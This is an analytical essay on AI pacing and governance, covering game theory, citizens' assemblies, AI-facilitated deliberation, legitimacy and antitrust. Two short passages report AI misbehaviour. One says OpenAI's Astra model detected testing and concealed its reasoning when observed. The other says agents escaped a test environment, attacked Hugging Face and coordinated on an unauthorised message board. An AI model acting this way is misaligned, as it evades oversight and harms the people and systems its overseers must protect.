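The companies fit the stag hunt fairly well. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI is acting like a hunter who will stay as long as the others do. The provision is also a convenient excuse, because a company that looks for carelessness in its rivals will probably find some.

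Not every company wants a coordinated slowdown, however. World Journal's Chinese-language editorial *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* attributes Nvidia's and Meta's opposition to self-interest. Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race, and Meta has not reached the top three. A company in third or fourth place may expect a slowdown to keep it there.

The rivalry between the United States and China, as described in World Journal's editorial and Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, looks more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma both call it. Trust can bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it only makes cheating safer. Lee, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, argues that both governments presumably know they could suffer a catastrophe, and that cooperating on safeguards would be rational but distrust prevents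 it. The editorial recommends tacit understandings, a minimum of trust and a hotline for serious incidents.

President Trump's remarks are better evidence against Landemore and Tang. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the United States leads China in AI and "I want to keep it that way". He may only have been bargaining, but if he means it, he values a lead above a shared slowdown, and the second table describes his choice. Beijing could have different preferences. Lee thinks it has strong reasons to control any AI that might hack state institutions or cause disorder. But if only Beijing prefers a shared slowdown, trust does not help, because Washington would race anyway and Beijing, expecting this, would race too.

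The game a government is playing depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose a lone racer's lead is worth 5 unless the race ends in disaster, which is worth 0. If the chance of disaster is r, racing alone is worth 5(1 − r) on average. Joint restraint, worth 4, is better than racing alone only if r is above 20%, which was also the concerned group's median forecast in the 2023 debate. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.12% values racing alone at 4.99 and faces a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster counts as −10 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 7%, still far above the sceptic's estimate.

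The claim that no government prefers racing ahead to joint restraint depends partly on a view of what causes the danger, and a government that rejects that view will reject the claim. An assembly that assured each side of the other's restraint would not change the mind of a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Scientific panels are more useful for persuading such a president.

### Verification and a witness

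Landemore and Tang argue that players in a stag hunt need assurance more than coercion. Each player needs verification that the others are holding back, and needs to hear it from a witness whom all sides believe.

Verification helps even if they are wrong about the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that if one side races, inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing early enough for the other to catch up, leaving both with 2. A cheat then gets 5 only one time in ten, and 2.3 on average. The side that held back gets 1.8 on average instead of 0. Holding back together still gives each side 4, which is now better than cheating, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. It is an easy one, because A should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that B will. The difficult assumption is that the other side can catch up. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei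 believes, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to win.

The inspectors would also need something they can reliably observe. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Inspectors should find it easier to check whether a company is training a larger model than it agreed to, because that takes many chips and a lot of electricity. An agreement about pace may therefore be easier to verify than one about safety.

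The essay proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and the leading laboratories. The assembly would act as the witness, but members chosen by lot cannot inspect a data centre themselves, so they would presumably have to set the limits and have evaluators report to them instead of to the companies. The members' advantage over the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit is that they have nothing to gain from a particular company's success.

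A 2021 pilot on climate change is a precedent for drawing such a body, and Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cited it when they made an earlier version of the proposal in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The pilot's organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, and local organisations then recruited candidates in each. An AI assembly of 100 drawn the same way would have about four Americans, 17 Chinese, five or six members from the European Union and 73 from elsewhere.

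Those numbers are fair to individuals, but they might not reassure the American and Chinese governments, whose trust is essential. American companies would bear most of the burden of a slowdown, and Washington could object that only four Americans had a say in it. It could also doubt that 17 people living under the Chinese government would feel free to contradict that government. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, is unlikely to trust a body designed with the help of a Taiwanese official. Independence from governments is desirable, but the assembly's testimony is useful here only if both governments believe it.

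### What the assembly would decide

"Pace" also needs a definition. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. An assembly that used this definition would have to choose the level and the date, but nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous.

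Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, would slow only some kinds of AI, and compares AI to transport, which includes both bicycles and rockets. Tang argues that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that developers should redirect computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. What AI is doing should also always be open to checking. This approach makes the burden of a slowdown smaller, because a patient waiting for a new drug might not face a delay if a specialised model can find it. But many discoveries come from general-purpose models, and the assembly would have to decide whether those are safe enough to keep accelerating.

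The assembly would not necessarily call for AI to slow down, though sceptics may suspect that its answer is a foregone conclusion. According to Hendrix, between 55% and 77% of adults in five American polls in 2026 said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But only about four members of the assembly would be American, and many governments at the Global Dialogue wanted access to AI more urgently than safeguards. Polls also give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* when introducing an interview with Tang. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast have not had to say what they would give up to slow it.

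Within a single country, legislation might work better than assurance. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require companies to pace their development with almost no preparation. A reader objected that no existing law allows this and that Congress would take too long to pass one. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants legislation, and his second essay on pacing lists five things it should include. But no legislature can bind both the United States and China, so assurance matters most between states.

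### Landemore's plan in three tiers

A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore proposed a faster process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would ask a broader question about what people want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. She was responding to a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. She complains that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. Given a few years, she would organise in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible. Because there may not be time, she suggests three tiers.

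| Tier | What happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | AI companies' chatbots ask their users questions, and the models combine the answers | A short interim draft within months, with regional differences |
| Online deliberation | People talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators | A richer text, corrected by people |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly | A text that ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

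If powerful AI arrives soon, there will at least be a draft. If it takes longer, the slower tiers can correct that draft before people treat it as settled. She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they started.

The first tier depends on the companies' reach, and ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users. But Landemore concedes that even a huge number of participants may be unrepresentative, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of the world's people use a chatbot and 40% of them favour a pause, compared with 60% of everyone else. Overall support is then 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 60%, or 57.6%. A consultation of 100 million users would put it at 40%, whereas a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would usually come within about three points of the true figure. Carnegie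 Endowment (2026) argues that AI can overcome the small size of traditional assemblies by combining far more people's contributions, but this does not correct for the people who are missing.

She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those corrections often took a century or more and an early draft on AI could guide decisions that nobody can reverse. The first tier would also exclude many of the world's poorest people, who have the most to lose if restricted access becomes the norm.

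The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She expects that countries that refuse to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research, chips and computing power. Losing that access could hurt a small country but would hardly affect the United States, whose companies own most of the computing power. Excluding countries would also be a form of coercion, which the essay with Tang tries to avoid.

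The two proposals also differ on the role of AI companies. In August Landemore called on Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to help run the consultation, while in September she and Tang wanted an assembly independent of the laboratories. The proposals are compatible if the companies only collect opinions about AI's purpose and a separate body decides on pace. It would be unwise to let companies run a consultation on how fast they may develop AI. In October Landemore discussed representation, expertise and the power of platforms in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026).

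### Five templates and a Citizens' Track

In 2024, Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, published an options paper with the organisations Iswe and Kiito. The paper describes five templates for global deliberation.

| Template | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review the findings of AI summits and scientific reports | A direct connection to decisions already under way | Officials and scientists choose the subjects |
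| An independent global assembly on AI | It can set its own agenda | No government has to reply |
| Dialogues spread across many countries | Many people take part in their own languages | Somebody has to combine very different results |
| A collective intelligence process that relies on technology | Fast, and open to large numbers | It favours people who are online |
| AI as a topic in other deliberative processes | Cheap, because the process already exists | AI competes for time with the main subject |

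Landemore's three tiers combine the technology, the dialogues and the independent assembly. The first template deserves more attention on the question of pace. Citizens could read the UN panel's annual report and tell governments which risks they would pay to reduce, which the panel is not allowed to do. This would keep the scientists' diagnosis of the risks separate from the citizens' judgment about costs.

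The paper also recommended four next steps: connecting deliberation to institutions, investing in it on a large scale, building ways to learn from it, and working with social movements. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly took up all four. The assembly launched in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It began with climate change and planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026.

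The Citizens' Track on AI focuses on making local community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Connected by Data runs its secretariat for now, and its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and groups in India, Uganda and elsewhere. The Track presented a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

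Governments could agree before the next Dialogue to answer citizens' recommendations. This is more modest than a worldwide body that sets the speed of AI, but also more likely to happen. It would give community assemblies some influence without anyone having to accept them as an arbiter, but it would not give the US or Chinese government the assurance that Landemore and Tang are looking for.

A single country could start sooner than a worldwide assembly. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a council of 100 representative Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, from candidates submitted by AI laboratories and others. Because the members would not write drafts themselves, they could not introduce a principle that every drafter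 had left out. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the members' training materials, which would give the industry a good deal of influence.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on sortition and deliberation, and should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The objection is strong here because an assembly that disbands after a few months cannot monitor a slowdown that has to last for years, whereas a trade union or a political movement can keep up the pressure. A permanent assembly with rotating members would partly solve this problem.

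### Letting AI run the discussion

Landemore's first two tiers need AI models to question people, combine their answers and lead discussions. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known test of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it.

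More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. This is a good result, but the human mediators were other participants rather than trained facilitators, and members exchanged views only through the machine. Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers, later suggested a global constitution for AI, an idea that Landemore took up.

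Anthropic had tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. This shows that a consultation can be fast, but answering an interviewer is not deliberation. The interviews also have not given the public a role in writing the company's rules. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution, published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

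With many more participants than the Habermas Machine's small groups had, an assembly would need to summarise the groups' summaries, which can lose minority objections. Suppose 5% of people, including those who manage badly defended hospitals, object to restricting access to a model. If people are randomly assigned to groups of five, and each group's statement includes an objection only when at least two members share it, this objection appears in about 2.3% of the statements. If the system then combines those statements in fives by the same rule, the objection appears in about 0.5% of the results. A view held by half of the people would appear in 81% of the first statements and more than 99% of the second. The hospitals' objection almost disappears even though no one is biased against them. The organisers could prevent this by keeping a separate list of objections and counting how many people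 raised each one.

The models' own values could distort the result further. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society, and the models tended to reduce the range of moral views. A model may badly summarise an argument that is very different from those it usually produces. Landemore also worries that people could not see how their answers became a text. Using several models in dialogue might leave a record of the positions adopted and abandoned, but a few companies would still control all the models. Outsiders could check the result more easily if the organisers published the original answers and let universities in different countries summarise them with models of their own choice.

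DemocracyNext is concerned about how AI tools affect an assembly's participants. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that assemblies train people in seven abilities, such as reasoning and listening, which weaken without practice. An AI tool can support these abilities or replace them.

| Ability | AI use that replaces it | AI use that supports it |
|---|---|---|
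| Reasoning | Weighing rival arguments for the members | Turning dense documents into audio or video |
| Tolerating conflict | Producing a consensus between people who never meet | Pointing out a strong objection the group has ignored |
| Reaching a shared judgment | Presenting a summary to the group as "what you said" | Offering a first draft for the group to revise |
| Facilitating | Deciding who speaks and for how long | Privately advising an inexperienced facilitator |

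By this standard, the Habermas Machine and Landemore's first tier mostly replace what members of an assembly do, and using AI agents to stand in for citizens replaces even more. Barry and Gubbels criticise such simulations in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, and the failed simulation of South Korea's nuclear panel supports their criticism. Chwalisz and colleagues think decisions are more trustworthy and legitimate when people practise these abilities, but they describe this as a hypothesis. The warning also applies more to an assembly that replaces its human facilitators to save money than to a consultation whose participants would otherwise have had no say.

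Taiwan has tried a compromise. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements made with AI, and then chose 447 people to deliberate at tables of ten. Tang explains that AI only facilitated, and that members had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went further. Being heard by nine people is valuable, but this rule makes it even harder for a minority view to get through than the rule in the example does. More recently, the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy let AI agents chair a citizens' discussion about phones in schools, according to UDN's *韓國瑜：嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性*. One agent's voice was based on Tang's. Human facilitators are preferable for a few hundred people, but 100 million people at tables of ten would need ten million facilitators.

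## When those who took no part should accept the result

An assembly of 100 people drawn from the whole world would have one member for every 82 million people. Nearly everyone else would only hear about the decision afterwards, and some would have to pay for it. They could reasonably doubt that the assembly is right, or accept that it is right and still deny that it may decide for them. The philosopher David Estlund expressed the second objection as a reply to an expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A virologist may convince you that an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, but that doesn't entitle her to decide whether your hospital can use the model.

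### Five grounds for authority

Expertise mainly gives people a reason to believe what a forum concludes. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that you also have reason to obey an authority if you would achieve your own aims better by following it than by deciding for yourself. An engineer ordered to disconnect a server during an attack has such a reason. The argument is weaker when people disagree about the aims, as they do about how much delay to accept for the sake of safety.

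A forum can also argue that its members resemble the population, so people like those who took no part reached this view after hearing the evidence. It can argue that an elected body gave it the task and can take the task away, that its procedure was fair, or that its past decisions turned out well. The forums in this table differ a good deal in which of these arguments they can make.

| Ground | Scientific panels | Citizens' assemblies | Talks between AI companies |
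|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on published research | Borrowed from witnesses | Strong on their own models, but with money at stake |
| Resemblance | Weak | Strong on the first day, if the lottery works | None |
| Authorisation | The UN panel has it from the General Assembly; the experts in the MIT study had none | Only if an elected body sets up the assembly | None without a law or a waiver |
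| Fair procedure | Fairly good, if members disclose their interests | Good for those in the room | Poor, because customers and the public are absent |
| Good results | Good on the ozone layer; unknown on AI | Mixed | Unknown |

How much authority a forum needs depends on what it asks of people. Expertise may be enough if the forum only publishes findings. But if it delays a medicine or blocks access to a model, the people who lose out need a reason to accept its decision, and most of them will not be experts or members of the forum.

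### Lafont's objection to small assemblies

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving assemblies chosen by lot the power to make decisions for the public would make the whole political system less legitimate. Everyone outside the assembly would have to defer to it blindly, and so would no longer govern themselves.

Suppose 45% of a country's people favour slowing the training of the most powerful models, and so do 45 of the 100 members of its assembly on the first day. After four weekends of evidence, 65 members favour it. Public support is still 45%, so the assembly no longer resembles the public on the question it is considering. An opponent who didn't attend hasn't been persuaded, though an organiser might tell her that she would have changed her mind if she had been there, and 35 members who heard the evidence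 still agree with her.

In 2004 an assembly chosen by lot in the Canadian province of British Columbia recommended a new voting system, with more than nine in ten members in favour. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the required 60%. In a second referendum, in 2009, only 39% did.

Landemore replies that elected parliaments require deference too, since few voters keep track of most of the laws their representatives pass. She also agrees that an assembly should not be closed, and in *Open Democracy* she wants citizens to be able to put subjects on the agenda by petition and to demand a referendum on the result. Ireland came close to this with abortion. In 2017, 64% of an assembly's members voted to allow it regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and the question went to a referendum, so voters did not have to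 defer to the assembly. In 2018, 66% of them voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one as another check. The public would then scrutinize any bill when it reached the elected chamber, or earlier, so people would not be deferring blindly. This answers only part of the objection. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. Publishing every session would let outsiders see what the members were doing, but it would not give them control over the members or reasons of their own to agree.

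Lafont would keep assemblies but have them only advise. *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) reproduces passages from her book in which she describes how minorities could use an assembly. When its considered opinion differs from the majority's, the minority can use the difference to challenge the majority and demand an answer. In the example above, supporters of a slowdown could ask why 20 members changed their minds, and opponents would have to address the reasons.

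Her standard is demanding, since nobody in a large country endorses every law after careful reflection. A national assembly largely meets her objection anyway if its recommendations go to a parliament or a referendum. The worldwide assembly that Landemore and Tang propose is harder to defend, because there is no world parliament to check it and no practical way to hold a world referendum. It should therefore only advise governments, at least at first, and they should have to respond publicly to its recommendations.

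Asking for advice can do harm if the government then ignores it, as the members of the French climate convention found. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) point out that earlier research on whether assemblies make decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public had not considered this possible harm. A government that doesn't intend to act on unwelcome advice might do better not to ask for it.

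### Choices that expertise does not settle

Expert bodies face a similar objection. Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is, but choosing which harms to study and how much risk to tolerate is not a technical matter. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Engineers can calculate whether a plant meets that limit, but not whether the limit should be 0.1% or 1%. People who live near the plant have as much right to an opinion on that as people who design it.

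One such choice was to count losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, as the experts in the MIT study did. Malawi produces well under $20 billion a year, so an AI failure that wiped out a full year of its output would fall below that financial threshold. Governments kept military AI out of the UN panel's mandate, although many people would put it first.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes, much as Xiyue does, that the public set priorities and experts implement them. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums and now works at IBM, thinks this would free experts to concentrate on technical problems. He also argues that it would rebuild trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as Tang and others introduced digital consultation. This is weak evidence, because Taiwan also changed its governing party in that period and handled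 the first year of Covid-19 unusually well.

This arrangement still leaves the public dependent on experts to tell it which risks exist, and people cannot prioritize a danger they have never heard of. A scientific panel could help by publishing a list of the subjects it considered but left out, with its reasons, and letting a citizens' assembly add to the list. This would take little effort and make the panel's omissions easier to challenge.

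### A state that holds the computing power and refuses

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and voted against the UN panel's appointment. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so no forum can order the United States to slow down. Trump has also called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Americans elected his government, which gives it a kind of authority that the UN panel lacks.

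But Americans elected their government to decide for Americans. Kenyans and Brazilians whom an escaped model might harm had no vote, so the US government cannot claim that they consented to the risk. The United States once made a similar argument against Canada, when fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another by fumes. The precedent is limited because Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and because the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which nobody can yet supply for a catastrophe that has not happened.

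A forum can still influence a state that rejects it. The voluntary accord that Trump signed in September includes several measures that safety researchers had asked for. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, companies have to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord also allows these measures to become law later. A government may accept a recommendation if it doesn't have to accept the body that made it, and a forum that cares more about safety than about credit should be content with that.

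Washington will also keep some influence over the UN panel, because the Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and the United States can veto any candidate for Secretary-General in the Security Council. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, stress how much depends on who succeeds António Guterres. China has the same veto, and its state media have complained of exclusion from the American side. Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily's objection that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

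### A country that pays without taking part

Most countries have had little or no part in setting the rules for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, belonged to every initiative, and 118 countries belonged to none. The Global South, meaning mostly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, has 88% of the world's population, according to *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* by Podar, Baffour and colleagues.

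Shortly before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, Podar and colleagues, who belong to a network of young campaigners, gave three possible reasons why governments miss such summits: they weren't invited, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda ignored their concerns. An invitation fixes only the first problem. Most governments sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue, but a delegation of two diplomats with no technical staff can't do much to question an account of what causes the danger.

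Excluding these countries can also make a decision worse. Suppose a forum of rich countries with a billion people restricts a model that finds software flaws. In those countries, each person's yearly chance of losing power in a cyberattack falls from 10% to 6%, so 40 million fewer people lose power each year. In the other countries, home to seven billion people, hospitals and utilities can no longer use the model to repair their systems. The chance there rises from 10% to 11%, so 70 million more people lose power each year. The forum's members can truthfully report that the restriction worked for them, and they may never learn about the harm elsewhere.

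Podar and colleagues also offer a precedent for the regulatory flight that Blomquist and colleagues warn about. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies shipped toxic waste to countries with weak environmental laws, until governments negotiated the Basel Convention to control the trade. Governments that had no part in making AI rules may feel little loyalty to them, and so do little to keep out AI work that moves to avoid them.

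They suggest that organisers consult absent governments after each summit. This helps, but by then the participants have usually agreed on a text and will be reluctant to reopen it. An absent country has more reason to accept a restriction if it can challenge the diagnosis behind it, if its hospitals get supervised access to the model for defence, and if the restriction ends on a fixed date unless the forum renews it with that country present. Hickok and colleagues report that Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI skills at the Dialogue in July. These could help pay for the staff that poorer countries need to take part, but money alone would compensate them for a decision without giving them a say in it.

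### Rival companies that agree on limits

An agreement between AI companies would not need any government to sign it and could take effect quickly, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by rival laboratories to slow down could count as a restriction of output, and a safety motive would then probably not make it legal.

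In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to host talks between laboratories or at least permit them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a law.

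Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported the slowdown, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that safety may require AI to slow down, but call the agreement a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune reports that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. In November a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and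 didn't decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The court said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. People who think competition is harmful in some industry have to persuade Congress.

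Much safety work doesn't raise this problem, though. The table arranges forms of cooperation roughly from the safest legally to the riskiest.

| What companies do together | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress for safety rules | Lawful; even the plaintiffs do not object |
| Warn one another about attacks and software flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, costs and plans |
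| Test models jointly or fund shared safety research | Often defensible; an existing law on joint research gives partial protection |
| Agree that a model with a certain ability must pass certain tests before release | Uncertain, because it affects products and release dates |
| Agree to limit computing power or slow development | Risky; a court could treat it as a restriction of output |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* traces the distinction to a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats. Officials seem willing to extend that approach to AI but not to go much further. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward,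 head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

Outside experts mostly agree with them. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow AI needs special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber's report on their answers, says most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought major developers had already shown that safety did not drive them, and wanted regulation before release instead. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber quotes the answers anonymously and gives no count, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

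Researchers disagree about how much cooperation the law prevents. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and looks for ways to allow it while keeping the core of competition policy. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The lawsuit gives Felstead's worry some support. Agency guidance describes what the agencies will prosecute, and judges may find it persuasive, but it does not stop customers from suing.

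The legal distinction is also a reasonable guide to what companies have the authority to decide. When they warn each other about an attack, hardly anyone loses, so outsiders have little to object to. When they agree on how fast AI may advance, they decide how long patients wait for a drug and which competitors can catch up, and neither group has a say. A legislature can make that decision with far more authority. A law would also solve the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But if Congress takes two years and he is right about the danger, the law will come too late. That is a good argument for a temporary waiver that a public body grants, supervises and can withdraw.

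### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The company that built a model often has the best evidence about the model's dangerous abilities, and publishing that evidence may help criminals. Anthropic released its August 2026 risk report with passages removed. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the missing passages would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company.

A summary can still tell the public a great deal. Holland & Knight describes the Hugging Face break-in without giving instructions for repeating it. About 1,200 agents escaped from a closed test environment in July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. A citizen can judge from this that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but not whether better confinement would have stopped them.

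| Arrangement | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | What happened, how often, and how sure the investigators are | The means to repeat the test or check what the summary omits |
| Access for a few vetted members of a forum | A check that the summary matches the evidence | An explanation that they can share in full with the other members |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | Knowledge of training and incidents as well as finished models | A judgment, on the public's behalf, of how much risk is acceptable |

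Evaluators hired by the companies they assess are less independent than the supervisors inside banks, with whom Amodei compares them. Bank supervisors in the United States are public officials with legal powers, while a company can usually choose a different evaluator the next year. The White House accord doesn't remove this weakness. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things.

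British courts have long faced a similar problem. In some national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a "special advocate" challenges secret evidence on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate can hardly communicate with that person, who may be the only one able to explain it. In 2009 the country's highest court ruled that people under strict security orders must be told at least enough about the allegations to answer them.

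A forum on AI could borrow both ideas. Its members would write the questions, and two evaluators, one of them nominated by the company's critics, would answer them from the secret evidence. Suppose the members ask whether a model helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluators could publish that it raised the success rate in a safe substitute task from 5% to 20%. They could also publish how many people they tested and whether anything they withheld points the other way. They would keep the recipe secret. They should also say when the secrecy can end, because a company can disclose a software flaw once everyone has repaired it, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

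When even a summary of the forum's reasoning is too dangerous to release, outsiders have to rely on trust, and the forum has less authority over them. It can reasonably ask them to accept a short emergency shutdown on that basis, but it should not ask them to accept a permanent restriction for reasons they may never hear.

### People not yet born

People born in 2100 may suffer from today's decisions, but they cannot attend a forum, vote or sue. Their interests also differ predictably from those of people alive today. If safety measures delay a cure by two years, some patients will die waiting for it, while people born in 2100 will have the cure either way. An irreversible catastrophe, however, would deprive those later people of their whole lives. A forum of living people is therefore likely to give full weight to the harm from delay and too little to irreversible disasters.

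Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and in the Japanese town of Yahaba some residents played the role of people living in 2060 when they discussed local policy. An AI forum could likewise ask a few members to speak for future generations. But nobody can check whether these members represent them correctly, and an advocate of almost any policy could claim that future people would want it. It would be safer to let these members question the others and demand reasons, without giving them extra votes. It would also be safer to require a larger majority for decisions that later generations could not reverse.
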